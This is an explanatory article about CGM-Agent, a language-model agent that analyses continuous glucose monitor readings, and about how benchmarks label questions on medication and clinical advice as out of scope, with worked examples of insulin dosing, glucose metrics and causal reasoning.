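# Why a language-model agent for glucose data declines medication and clinical-advice questions

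## What does a glucose data-analysis agent do?

A glucose data-analysis agent is a program that answers plain-language questions about a person's glucose readings. A language model interprets the question, picks from a fixed set of analysis functions and turns the resulting numbers into a reply. The intended users are people with diabetes, many of whom wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that records glucose every 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can, for example, compare last week's readings with those from the week before. It declines questions about medication and clinical advice, such as what a drug does or whether a different way of dosing would help.

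One such system is CGM-Agent, which Cui, Emami and colleagues built at Dartmouth College and Emory University and tested on a benchmark of 4,180 questions (*If Only My CGM Could Speak*, 2026).

### What diabetes treatment asks of a person

The hormone insulin lets muscle and fat take up glucose and limits how much glucose the liver produces. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, while people with type 2 respond weakly to it and make less of it over the years. About 40 million people in the United States had diabetes in 2023, according to *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Everyone with type 1 needs to take insulin, and roughly 30% of US adults with type 2 needed it in 2022.

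A healthy pancreas releases insulin steadily overnight and between meals, and in bursts of about four hours with food, as Home explains in *An overview of insulin therapy for the non‐specialist* (2025). Each pattern supplies about half of the daily total, and treatment copies both. Long-acting basal insulin covers the background need, and a dose of rapid-acting insulin, called a bolus, covers a meal. Many people calculate the bolus by dividing the grams of carbohydrate in the meal by the number of grams one unit covers for them. Someone whose single unit covers 10 grams would take 6 units for a 60-gram meal. Most automated pumps still require the user to enter the carbohydrate by hand.

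A correction dose is extra rapid-acting insulin taken to lower high glucose. Before taking one, the person has to allow for insulin on board, which is insulin from earlier doses that is still lowering glucose. Overlapping doses can push glucose too low some hours after a meal, and low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can be life-threatening. A safe dose depends on food, exercise and earlier doses as well as the current reading.

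Many people with type 2 diabetes take a GLP-1 receptor agonist as well or instead. These drugs imitate a gut hormone, raising insulin release when glucose is high, slowing stomach emptying and reducing appetite. Home describes them as generally the first injectable drug for type 2 diabetes, with basal insulin added if they don't lower glucose enough. They rarely cause hypoglycaemia on their own. Tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro, acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP.

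### What the sensor records

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) uses a sensor just under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid around the cells, not in the blood, according to *How Do Glucose Monitors Measure Sugar Levels in the Blood?*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST. Glucose reaches that fluid after it reaches the bloodstream, so readings can run a few minutes behind a fingerstick test, as the Cleveland Clinic notes. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 288 readings a day and about 4,000 in two weeks. Each reading records the time and the glucose level in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), but not meals, doses or exercise.

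Continuous glucose monitors (CGMs) are becoming routine. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards recommend a CGM from the onset of diabetes for people on insulin, people on other treatments that can cause hypoglycaemia, and anyone else whose care it helps, according to *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians.

The older yardstick is A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. An average can hide a good deal. Two people with the same A1C may have very different days, one close to target throughout and the other swinging between high and low, as *Time in Range as a Marker of Concurrent Glycemic and Lipid Improvement* points out. CGM metrics bring out the difference. The American Diabetes Association's Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *6. Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, gives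 the standard definitions and goals:

- **Time in range (TIR)** is the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The goal for most adults is above 70%, or nearly 17 hours a day.
- **Time below range** is the share under 70 mg/dL. The goal is under 4%, a little less than an hour a day, with under 1% below 54 mg/dL. For older adults the committee relaxes the goal for time in range to 50% and tightens this one to 1%.
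- **Glucose variability** usually means the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The goal is 36% or less. Take two people who both average 150 mg/dL, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the other of 75. Their coefficients are 20% and 50%.
- **Wear time** is the share of a period for which the sensor supplied readings. The committee asks for 70% of 14 days, or just under ten days' worth. With less than that, a good time in range may only describe the hours when the sensor happened to be working.

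### Why ordinary code does the arithmetic

A language model generates text by predicting each piece from what comes before it. Averaging two weeks of glucose readings takes thousands of exact additions, and text prediction has no separate step for doing them. A model working directly from a long list of readings therefore tends to estimate a plausible average rather than calculate it.

In *LLM-CGM*, Healey and Kohane (2024) pasted up to 14 days of glucose readings into the prompt of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked it questions from a 30-question benchmark. GPT-4 performed so poorly that they left its scores out of their results. When asked for the mean glucose, it replied that a precise calculation wasn't feasible and gave a range of roughly 180 to 220 mg/dL.

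The same model did far better when it wrote a Python script and a computer ran it. Across ten people's records, five simulated and five real, the scripts returned the correct mean, minimum and standard deviation every time. The errors were in interpretation. Asked about glycaemic variability, GPT-4 returned the standard deviation for all ten records without dividing it by the mean. It never correctly answered whether today's control was better than yesterday's, and the prompt had not included today's date. A second set-up, which let GPT-4 run and revise its code, got time in range right for only one record of ten.

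GPT-4 did better in a follow-up study, *A case study on using a large language model* (Healey, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It wrote code for ten simulated two-week records, and nine of the ten standard metrics were correct in every record. For the tenth, time above 180 mg/dL, GPT-4 left out the time above 250 in four records, probably because the prompt called the range "level 1", a label that recent guidelines reserve for 181 to 250. Cui and colleagues cite both studies for the statement that GPT-4 frequently misapplies diabetes-specific calculations, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

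Two clinicians also graded GPT-4's written summaries in that study and found errors of judgement. Some summaries described high glucose as a concern for people whose glucose was well controlled, and the graders feared this could lead a patient to overcorrect into hypoglycaemia.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its scores are out of date. The problem of inconsistent definitions is less tied to one model, because a model that writes a new script for each question can define a metric differently each time. Healey and colleagues saw the code vary from case to case under an identical prompt. In CGM-Agent, the functions are already written, and the model only chooses among them and fills in dates and thresholds, so the same call on the same data always gives the same number. This design also improves privacy because the functions run on the user's device, and a model on a company's servers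 receives only summaries, such as an average, and never the glucose series itself. However, the agent cannot compute anything for which nobody has written a function.

### Three layers and two paths

The **Input Processor** runs first and checks whether glucose readings can answer the question. If they can, it rewrites the question in precise terms. For example, "How's my sugar" becomes a request for mean glucose and wear time. The benchmark sorts questions that the readings can't answer into several categories, including medication consultation.

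The Analytical Agent turns the rewritten question into function calls. It uses one prompt to decide whether the request is a single task or several, and a second to handle the execution. The code then returns the results.

The **Response Generator** writes the reply. It is meant to answer directly with specific numbers, state the period and metrics behind them so the user can spot a misreading, and add brief clinical context where relevant.

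Cui and colleagues write the path for an answerable question as q → q′ → R → y. The user's question q becomes a refined question q′, the functions produce results R, and the Response Generator turns these into the reply y. For a declined question the path is q → e → y, where e is an explanation of why the readings cannot answer the question. This path skips the Analytical Agent, so no function runs.

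In one of the paper's examples of the second path, a user asks whether splitting insulin boluses reduces the total daily dose. The agent replies that it has no access to insulin logs, explains that answering would require comparing total units across different periods, and recommends reviewing the insulin records with a healthcare provider.

### "What's my TIR last weekend?"

The paper traces this question through the first layer, the Input Processor, which receives the user's words and the current date, Wednesday 10 January 2024. It marks the question answerable and rewrites it as a request for time in range and wear time on 6 and 7 January. The user didn't mention wear time, but the layer adds it because a percentage may be unreliable if the record has gaps.

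A list of dates counts as one task, so the Analytical Agent doesn't split the request. The toolkit has a function for each remaining step: selecting the readings for those dates, finding how often the sensor records, measuring wear time, computing the share of readings in range, and averaging over the days.

Suppose the sensor recorded 260 of a possible 288 readings on Saturday, with 195 in range, and only 150 on Sunday, with 135 in range. Time in range is then 75% on Saturday, with 90% wear, and 90% on Sunday, with 52% wear. The toolkit averages the two daily percentages to get 82.5%. It also returns a second average that counts only days with at least 70% wear, which is 75% here because only Saturday qualifies. The model receives both averages and the number of days used for each. A good reply would name the dates, give both averages, mention Sunday's missing readings and perhaps add that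 the usual goal for time in range is above 70%.

Gaps like these occur in real records. Cui and colleagues took their test data from 19 people, 11 with type 1 diabetes and 8 with type 2. In the type 2 group, between 4% and 86% of the expected readings were missing.

The process is slow for a chat. In a test on one person's data, the Analytical Agent made about eight model calls per question and took 83 seconds on average with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Cui and colleagues expect caching and parallel processing to shorten the wait.

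### What the toolkit can compute

The toolkit has fourteen functions. Most of them calculate something, and a few only prepare or collect data for the others.

| Purpose | What the functions produce |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Readings for chosen dates or hours; the sensor's recording interval; wear time |
| Describing a day | Time in, below and above range; mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation; two estimates of A1C from mean glucose; lowest and highest reading; number of low and high episodes of 15 minutes or more |
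| Looking across days | Averages; number of days that meet a condition; lowest and highest daily values; difference and ratio between two periods; rapid rises and falls; a plot of the average 24-hour profile |

The agent's tools only describe glucose readings that the sensor has already recorded. None of them converts a reading into units of insulin, looks up what a medicine does or estimates a person's risk of complications.

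In a pilot, Cui and colleagues added functions for insulin and carbohydrate logs to the toolkit. On 132 new questions, 99.8% of the agent's values were correct. The new functions total past doses and describe glucose in the one to three hours after them, but they don't recommend the next dose.

The toolkit limits what the code can calculate, but the model still writes the sentences around the result. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, a user asks how long after eating their glucose rises, and the agent reports a rise of 30.6 mg/dL in 15 minutes, starting at 9:37 one morning. The glucose record has no mealtimes, so this result shows when a rise happened, not how long after eating it began. The reply then adds that glucose typically rises within 15 to 60 minutes of eating, which is general knowledge from the model rather than something computed from the user's data.

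### How accurate the answers are

The agent's value accuracy was 94% on synthetic questions and 88% on real users' questions. Value accuracy is the share of numerical outputs that fall within 1% of a reference answer. Cui and colleagues produced the reference answers by choosing the right function calls for each question and running them.

Software generated the 2,470 questions in the synthetic set from templates with explicit dates and metrics. Three of the six models reached 94% on this set, including two of the smaller, cheaper ones, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The open-weight Nemotron-Nano scored lowest, at 67%.

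The 1,710 "real" questions are variations on only 30, which three CGM users supplied in interviews. The researchers filled these in with different dates, time windows and thresholds for the 19 people's records. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best result, 88%.

Most of the difficulty lies in working out what the user meant. "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" could call for an average, a list of sharp drops or a plot, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. "This afternoon" might start at noon or at one. Some of the measured errors are defensible answers to a vague question. The Input Processor helps with interpretation. When Cui and colleagues removed it, value accuracy fell from 88% to 82%, and the match between the agent's function calls and the reference calls fell much further. In a smaller test on four people's records, letting the agent ask one clarifying question, such as which hours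 count as "dawn", raised average value accuracy from 85% to 89%. A simulated user supplied the clarifications, so real conversations may go less smoothly.

Gemini 3.0 Pro scored the outputs, including its own, which weakens the evaluation. The researchers checked 40 samples by hand and found close agreement on the function calls, but 40 is a small sample for a benchmark of this size.

Neither the 88% nor the 94% figure measures whether the agent declines the right questions. The 88% covers only the 1,197 user-derived questions that the benchmark labels answerable. It excludes the other 513, 30% of the user-derived set, which the agent should decline. The answerable questions include 399 proxy questions, which ask about unrecorded behaviour such as exercise. The researchers rewrote these as questions about glucose in a chosen time window, and an answer counts as correct if it gives the right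 number for that window, whatever the person was actually doing. The 94% comes from running the Analytical Agent without the Input Processor, which decides whether to decline a question.

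## Which questions are labelled out of scope?

The 513 questions that CGM-Agent should decline are based on questions that three people had about their own glucose. Cui and colleagues recruited adults who have diabetes and wear a CGM, and asked them to write down the questions they had when they looked at their readings. The participants did not share their readings. Anyone who submitted at least ten questions received a $10 gift card. The instructions asked for questions about past hours, days or months, and gave "Is my blood glucose high or low right now?" as an example of what to avoid.

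The researchers removed identifying details from the 30 original questions, called seed questions, and standardised their wording before making the 1,710 variations. Of these variations, 798 are directly answerable, 399 are proxy questions and 513 are unanswerable.

Proxy and unanswerable questions can both depend on something the sensor doesn't record. In a proxy question, a stretch of time can stand in for the missing information. A workout happens at a particular hour, so a question about time in range during exercise can become one about time in range from 5 to 7 p.m. Someone who asks about patterns around their menstrual cycle gets a plot of their average day over chosen dates. A question about insulin totals is unanswerable because they can't be calculated from glucose readings over any time window.

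### Four reasons for declining

In the main text of their paper, Cui and colleagues define unanswerable questions as those that need data other than glucose. An appendix adds two more kinds, questions that call for prediction or causal proof and questions that call for medication consultation. Its table of examples adds a fourth, questions that are unanswerable because of the sensor's limits.

A missing modality is a kind of data that the agent would need to answer a question but doesn't have. For example, it would need a log of doses and times to answer the question of whether splitting boluses reduces the daily dose. For the question of which foods are generally safe to eat without a massive bolus, the paper's stated reason for declining is the lack of a food log.

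The example of a prediction question is whether three days of stable glucose make the coming days more likely to be stable. The agent describes past data and has no model of the future. Causal questions take the form "Did X cause Y?", and glucose readings alone can't answer them. A lower average after a change of diet could also be due to a new drug or a less stressful week.

One question labelled out of scope is which readings were probably wrong. Pressure on the sensor during sleep can produce a false low, and a sensor's calibration can drift. Confirming either requires the sensor's raw electrical signal or outside calibration values, but the agent has only the processed readings.

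Medication consultation covers requests for specific medical advice, questions about what a drug does in the body and questions about long-term prognosis. Cui and colleagues exclude these because they require professional clinical judgement. Their example is a question about the diabetes drug Mounjaro.

The four reasons overlap. The benchmark lists the question about splitting boluses under missing data, but it is also about causation and treatment. An insulin log would supply the daily totals, but a drop in them could still have another cause, such as smaller meals. A food diary could show which meals came before high glucose, but not which foods are "generally safe". Past data could partly address even the question about stability, since someone with months of readings could check how often three steady days were followed by three more.

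The medication consultation label doesn't cover every declined question about medication. Three of the five published examples mention insulin or a drug, but only the Mounjaro question has that label.

The prompt that sorts the questions uses yet another grouping, with general medical knowledge, future predictions and questions that strictly need insulin or food logs under a single heading, "Medical/External". It doesn't mention treatment advice, causal proof or faulty readings, so the model has to infer that these belong there.

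### Taking apart the Mounjaro question

The participant asked how Mounjaro affects insulin intake, what it does to insulin-to-carb ratios in the long term, and whether those ratios will go back to what they were. The ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers.

The effect of tirzepatide, the drug in Mounjaro, on insulin intake is mostly a matter of general drug knowledge, and published studies have measured it in groups of people. De Fano, Tortoriello and colleagues (2026), in *Tirzepatide for Excess Weight in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, reviewed the records of ten adults who added tirzepatide to treatment with an automated insulin pump. Their average daily insulin fell from 59.8 to 33.9 units in three months, but the study had no control group and the participants also reported eating less carbohydrate. A larger study of 76 people, *Real‐World Effectiveness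 and Safety of Tirzepatide in Type 1 Diabetes and Obesity*, found a smaller drop of 26.8%, with bolus insulin falling by 31% and basal insulin by 21%.

Most of the fall in insulin dose seems to come early. *Unveiling the Therapeutic Potential of the Second-Generation Incretin Analogs Semaglutide and Tirzepatide* summarises a study in which Karakus and colleagues followed eleven pump users for eight months. The users' median daily dose fell from 73.9 to 51.7 units within two months, then to 46.2 in the third month. An agent could report these figures without using any glucose readings, but it would need a source on drugs, which CGM-Agent doesn't have.

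The insulin-to-carb ratio, by contrast, is a setting in one person's treatment, and a group average can't determine it. In the study by De Fano and colleagues, daily insulin fell by an average of 25.9 units with a standard deviation of 23.2, so people's responses differed widely. One participant lost more than 25% of their body weight and another less than 3% on the same dose schedule. The study did not report insulin-to-carb ratios. Mealtime insulin fell by 46% on average and reported carbohydrate by 24%, which suggests that each unit was covering more food, but this is an inference from group averages.

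A mistake here could cause harm. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate before someone starts the drug and 15 grams a few months later. A 60-gram meal would then need 4 units instead of 6. Someone who kept the old ratio would take 2 units too many and could become hypoglycaemic. Switching to the new ratio too early would mean taking too little insulin.

Whether the ratios will return to their earlier values is a question about prognosis, the likely future course of a condition. The question is also incomplete because it doesn't say whether the person will stay on Mounjaro, which may affect the answer. De Fano and colleagues note that their three months of data cover only the initial period of dose adjustment, and they call for longer-term data. Even a complete log of the user's insulin and meals up to today would not answer this part of the question.

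Cui and colleagues give the whole question one label because they count both drug mechanisms and long-term prognosis as clinical advice. This is a broad use of the term, since reporting that people on a drug needed less insulin is closer to the information in a package leaflet than to dosing advice. However, someone who takes both Mounjaro and insulin could easily treat "30% less" as guidance for their own next dose. For an agent with no drug reference and only one label per question, declining the whole question is the cautious choice. The agent could still offer to compare the person's time in range before and after they started the drug.

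### Nine questions behind the 513

The unanswerable set is much less varied than a reader might expect from its size. If the researchers made the same number of versions of each of the 30 seed questions, the 1,710 questions include 57 versions of each seed, or three for each of the 19 people whose glucose records the benchmark uses. The labels then correspond to 14 directly answerable seeds, 7 proxy seeds and 9 unanswerable ones. The paper does not state this breakdown, but another figure supports the inference. The test of clarifying questions used 63 questions per person, which matches three versions of each of the 21 answerable seeds.

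The five published examples would then be more than half of the distinct unanswerable questions. One of them is a medication consultation, and the labels of the other four seeds are unpublished, so the benchmark would contain between one and five distinct medication-consultation questions.

Making more versions of these questions adds little. The 57 versions of the Mounjaro question probably differ in little more than the reference date supplied with them, because the question contains no date, time window or threshold to vary and the Input Processor does not receive the glucose record. A model that consistently got this one question wrong would fail 11% of the unanswerable set.

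The 30% share of unanswerable questions is also a poor guide to what CGM users ask in daily life, because it comes from three people who were told to ask about the past. Treatment questions are most pressing when glucose is high and the person wants to know how much insulin to take, and the instructions steered participants away from that moment. None of the published examples is a request for a dose.

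### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

When the Input Processor declines a question, it outputs "false" in an answerability field and explains why in free text. No field records the reason as a category, and Cui and colleagues score only the yes-or-no decision. A model could decline the Mounjaro question citing the lack of an insulin log and still receive full credit. The user might then conclude that connecting their pump would get them an answer.

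The label also doesn't depend on whether the record contains the readings needed to answer. At least one person in the type 2 group has 153 days without readings. A request for time in range on one of those days is still labelled answerable, and the gap only shows up when the code runs.

What counts as out of scope also depends on the system. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a broker, a program that sits between a person's wearable data, such as sleep and heart rate, and any AI agent that queries it. The broker deliberately offers no medians or percentages, so a request for a median heart rate is out of scope. It also treats blood glucose as a sensitive category and refuses questions that name it before any model runs. It would therefore refuse "What was my average blood glucose last week?", which is a routine request for CGM-Agent. The label "unanswerable"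 alone would not show whether the obstacle was privacy, a missing function or a need for medical judgement.

### Finer labels in other benchmarks

One alternative is to label the correct action. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) give a model four options: call a tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly, or say that it can't answer. They started from human-written questions from an existing test of tool use. For cases that need a follow-up question, they had a model remove one required detail from the original. For unanswerable cases, they had it write a related question that the available tool could not answer. For example, a request for a student's grades is unanswerable if the tool holds only basic student records.

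The distinction applies well to glucose data. "What was my time in range?" lacks a date, which the user can supply. "How much insulin did I take last week?" needs a log that the agent can't reach, so asking for a date won't help. Every question in When2Call requires a tool, so Ross and colleagues count any direct answer as a hallucination. For a glucose agent, the equivalent would be making up a weekly insulin total.

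Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train models on the same four actions in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, where a direct answer can be correct. A direct answer suits a question such as "What does time in range mean?", which needs no personal data. Their training method gives partial credit to a model that asks for more information when it should have said it was unable to answer. This mistake matters more for treatment questions than partial credit implies, because asking for someone's insulin-to-carb ratio suggests that a dose recommendation will follow.

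The four-way choice still doesn't record why an agent can't answer. The question about splitting boluses and the Mounjaro question would both get "unable". *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the reason instead, listing eight situations in which an agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The glucose examples below are illustrations, not items from that benchmark.

| Reason for not acting | When the agent can notice | Illustration with glucose data |
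|---|---|---|
| Missing critical detail | From the request | "What was my time in range?", with no dates |
| Ambiguous request | From the request | "Clean up my readings", which could mean hiding, correcting or deleting them |
| Conflicting constraints | From the request | "Average my weekend readings, using only Monday to Friday" |
| High-stakes action without adequate justification | From the request | "Change the carb ratio in my pump" |
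| Insufficient tools | From the request and the list of tools | A request for insulin totals when every function reads glucose |
| Failure of an essential tool | After running tools | The only function that loads the readings returns an error |
| Conflicting evidence | After running tools | The user reports wearing the sensor all week, but the record covers two days |
| Newly discovered risk | After running tools | Readings due for deletion turn out to be needed by a clinic |

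None of the eight reasons is a need for clinical judgement. The Mounjaro question fits best under "insufficient tools", but that label implies that better tools would let the agent answer it. Liu and colleagues also assign only one reason to each instruction. This lets them measure each reason separately, but the labels can't show when an agent should decline a question for several reasons.

Another scheme, in *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), distinguishes three gaps and assigns a response to each. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it by name. If the agent can't confirm a fact, it runs one limited check before deciding. If nobody has authorised a consequential step, it pauses and requests approval. Approval is enough for booking a flight but not for settling a medication question, because a person can approve a new insulin dose without knowing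 whether it is safe.

*WearableQA* (2026) labels each question by the type of reasoning it requires. About 2,700 questions require calculation from sensor data, and about 1,400 require clinical or physiological interpretation, including prognosis and recommendations. The benchmark supplies correct answers for both types. A "clinical" label therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should decline a question, so an annotation needs to record the type of reasoning separately from whether the agent should decline.

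### How to annotate medication questions

A better scheme would label each part of a question separately. For each part, annotators would record the right action, whether a wrong answer could change a dose, and what is missing, chosen from a fixed list that includes data, a function, a drug reference and clinical judgement. The training records that Zhou and colleagues use already keep the correct action, the rationale and the target answer in separate fields. Adding a fixed list of reasons would let a program check whether a model declined for the right reason.

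Take a mixed question: "My average has dropped since I started Mounjaro in March. Is that the drug, and should I cut my basal insulin?" Its annotation might look like this:

| Part | What is missing | Right action | Could a wrong answer change a dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the average dropped since March? | The exact start date | Ask for the date, then compare the two periods | Possibly |
| Did Mounjaro cause the drop? | Evidence that rules out other causes | Report the timing and decline to name a cause | Possibly |
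| Should the person cut their basal insulin? | Clinical judgement, plus insulin and food records | Decline and refer them to their diabetes team | Yes |

A single yes-or-no label works badly for a question that asks for both a comparison of glucose readings and treatment advice. If CGM-Agent marks the question unanswerable, it skips the analysis, and the user doesn't get a comparison that the readings could support. If it marks the question answerable, the Response Generator receives the request for treatment advice in the user's original words, with no instruction to decline it.

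The choice of annotators matters too. For *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark of questions about health records, three computer science graduate students independently checked whether each unanswerable question fitted its category. Agreement between each pair was 86% to 91% after correction for chance, and the benchmark kept only questions on which all three agreed. Computer science students are a reasonable choice for deciding whether a database has a certain column, but deciding whether a question needs clinical judgement calls for people who treat diabetes. Discarding every disagreement would also remove many of the mixed questions, so a medication benchmark should keep those and record how the annotators split.

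It should also include pairs of questions that differ in one respect, as Liu and colleagues do for other kinds of task. For example, a model can use glucose readings to answer "Did my time in range change after I started Mounjaro on 1 March?" but not "Should my carb ratio change after I started Mounjaro on 1 March?" A model that declines both is probably reacting to the name of the drug.

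## Where does data analysis end and medical advice begin?

Annotators must know where the need for clinical judgement begins before they can mark a question as needing it. For example, one person's two-week record might show 62% of readings in range, 36% above 180 mg/dL and 2% below 70, with glucose rising past 200 after breakfast on most mornings. That person could ask at least five kinds of question about the record.

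| Kind of question | Example | What the answer needs besides the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "What was my time in range?" | A definition of the range and enough wear time |
| Comparison | "Does that meet the goal?" | A published goal, and facts about the person that show whether it applies |
| Explanation | "Why am I high after breakfast?" | Records of food, insulin, sleep and activity, plus assumptions about what would have happened otherwise |
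| Forecast | "Will I be high tomorrow morning?" | A model that links past readings to future ones, and reason to think tomorrow will be similar |
| Recommendation | "Should I take more insulin with breakfast?" | The likely effect of each option, a way to weigh the harms, and someone responsible for the choice |

The table moves from the readings towards treatment, but the difficulty doesn't rise steadily. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if something had been different. Explanations are counterfactual because saying that a late bolus caused a high implies that an earlier one would have prevented it or made it smaller.

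Forecasting can require less expert knowledge than explaining. Once someone has chosen the inputs and the output, a learning algorithm can find the link between them without further expert help, and anyone can check its forecasts against what happens next. A causal claim, such as that an earlier bolus would have changed a morning's glucose readings, can't be checked this way because the morning with the earlier bolus never happened.

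An accurate forecast doesn't show what to do. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, an algorithm finds that a previous hospital stay predicts death in people with heart failure, but that doesn't mean that refusing to admit patients would save lives. Insulin logs can mislead in the same way. People take correction doses when their glucose is high, so large corrections and high readings occur together. A forecasting program can use that link, but someone who took it for cause and effect would wrongly conclude that insulin raises glucose.

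*From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) describes an agent designed to make forecasts and recommendations, which requires a much more complex system than CGM-Agent. One component models how each person absorbs food, and another repeatedly revises a meal and checks the predicted glucose response. The agent does not adjust medication doses. The experiments used public datasets, so the reported reduction in glucose swings presumably depends on accurate predictions for meals that nobody ate.

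General medical knowledge isn't enough to advise a patient. Google's Med-PaLM 2, now an old model, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) point out in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* that such a score doesn't show that a model can advise a particular patient on tapering a particular diabetes drug. They argue that the model lacks causal knowledge about that patient, which a higher exam score would not supply.

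### Would more data make the question answerable?

CGM-Agent declines both "How much insulin did I take last week?" and "Should I take more insulin with breakfast?" They differ in whether more data would be enough to answer them. An insulin log would answer the first question, but it would only help with the second.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, state the condition formally. Let s be everything true of a person's week, r(s) the data that such a week produces, and τ(s) the quantity the user wants to know. The data identify τ only if

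r(s₁) = r(s₂) implies τ(s₁) = τ(s₂).

Suppose two people have identical glucose readings for a week, but one took 200 units of insulin and the other took 300. Any calculation that uses only glucose must give the same insulin total for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Sosa and Betancourt prove that neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can fix this. Insulin pump records for that week would provide the missing total.

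A recommendation also requires a rating of how bad each possible outcome would be. Sosa and Betancourt describe a decision as choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, where a loss function supplies those ratings. The data can help estimate how likely the outcomes are, but they don't contain the ratings.

Even with a flawless forecast, whether to take a correction dose at bedtime can depend on how bad a serious low would be for that person. Suppose the forecast is one hour of high glucose and a 5% chance of a serious low with the dose, or four hours and a 1% chance without it. If a serious low is as bad as 20 hours of high glucose, taking the dose is equivalent to 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 hours of high glucose and skipping it to 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 4.2 hours, so taking it is better. Someone who lives alone and no longer feels lows coming might count a serious low as 200 hours. The totals are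 then 11 hours with the dose and 6 without it, so skipping it is better.

A person's illnesses, other drugs and preferences are also data, and a long enough intake form would turn much of what looks like judgement into recorded facts. But someone still has to decide how bad a serious low is compared with hours of high glucose, and someone has to answer for the result. Sosa and Betancourt accept that future AI systems may contribute to every part of an analysis, but argue that competence alone doesn't give a system the authority to weigh the harms or accept the remaining risk. The test therefore shows that connecting another data source isn't enough to qualify software to advise on doses, though it doesn't prove that software can never do so.

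### Adding insulin and carbohydrate logs

In a pilot, Cui and colleagues added some of the missing data for the people with type 1 diabetes and left the rest of the system unchanged. Half of the 132 questions were about daily totals of insulin or carbohydrate, and half were about glucose after a recent dose or after eating. Gemini 3.0 Flash made 97.8% of the function calls that the reference answers required and reached a value accuracy of 0.998.

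The same model reached 86% on the answerable questions from real users, so the pilot questions were probably much less ambiguous. The total averages exactly 12 questions for each of the 11 people, which suggests that the pilot repeated the same dozen questions across records. The pilot is good evidence that the agent can retrieve and combine new kinds of data, but weak evidence about how it would handle real users' questions about insulin.

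Connecting the logs lets the agent answer "How much insulin did I take on Tuesday?" but not "Should I change my dose?", which requires a judgement about the person's goals, risk of lows, other illnesses and other drugs. For example, kidney disease can make insulin last longer, and steroid tablets can raise glucose for as long as someone takes them. The pilot logs don't record whether a person has kidney disease or takes steroids.

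"What is my insulin sensitivity?" is a less obvious case. Insulin sensitivity is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose. The Input Processor's prompt gives this question as an example of one to decline because answering it requires insulin or food logs. The pilot supplies those logs, so that reason no longer holds. But the answer is a causal estimate that people use to calculate correction doses. An agent that declined only for lack of data would start providing a dosing parameter as soon as someone connected a pump.

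### "Is my time in range good?"

For most adults, 62% time in range is below the 70% goal, while 2% of time below 70 mg/dL is within the 4% limit. For older adults, the goal is 50% and the limit is 1%, so the same readings meet the goal for time in range but exceed the limit for lows. A younger adult with these numbers may need more treatment, and an older adult may need less. The American Diabetes Association advises reducing or changing therapy when someone exceeds the limit for lows.

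The 62% is the wrong figure to use in pregnancy, because the recommended range is 63 to 140 mg/dL, according to *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)*, a guidance paper in German. For people with type 2 diabetes who don't take insulin, there is little evidence for setting a goal. The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* suggests using the insulin users' goals for now.

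Age alone isn't enough to choose an A1C goal. According to *Type 1 diabetes, ageing and frailty*, guidelines set a goal below 7.0–7.5% for robust older adults and below 8% for frail ones. For people with severe frailty and limited life expectancy, the main aim is to avoid low blood glucose, whatever the A1C.

One more fact may be enough here. If the user knows the goal they set with their clinician, comparing the percentage with it is arithmetic. CGM-Agent doesn't receive that goal or the user's age or health. The safest direct answer gives the percentage, names the group the published goal is for, and reports time below range.

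### "Why am I high after breakfast?"

Even calling a reading "high" depends on the threshold. McGill and colleagues compare two US guidelines. The American Diabetes Association recommends a peak below 180 mg/dL one to two hours after a meal starts, while the American Association of Clinical Endocrinology notes that reaching an A1C of 6.5% or less may require a two-hour value below 140 mg/dL. A two-hour reading of 165 is high only by the stricter figure, while the morning readings above 200 in the example are high by both.

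The readings can show how often a morning rise happens, when it starts and how far it goes, but they can't distinguish a large breakfast from a late or small bolus. *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* lists other influences, including sleep, activity, stress and missed medication, and warns against interpreting a single trace in isolation. One high morning is poor evidence about its cause because responses vary from day to day, and even identical meals can produce similar overall patterns with different peaks and recovery times. In *Diet, physical activity, and sleep in relation to postprandial glucose responses*, 77% of the variation in after-meal glucose responses was within individuals and 23% was between them.

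Logs would narrow the possibilities. An agent might find that the rise was smaller on mornings when the person took insulin 15 minutes before eating. But those could be unhurried weekend mornings with a different breakfast, and adjusting for every recorded difference would not reliably fix the comparison. Hernán and colleagues give smoking in pregnancy as an example. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked have lower mortality than those whose mothers didn't. An analysis that adjusts for birth weight can make smoking look protective, because smoking affects birth weight. Similarly, comparing only mornings with the same glucose an hour after breakfast would hide much of the benefit of taking insulin earlier, because earlier insulin helps partly by lowering that reading.

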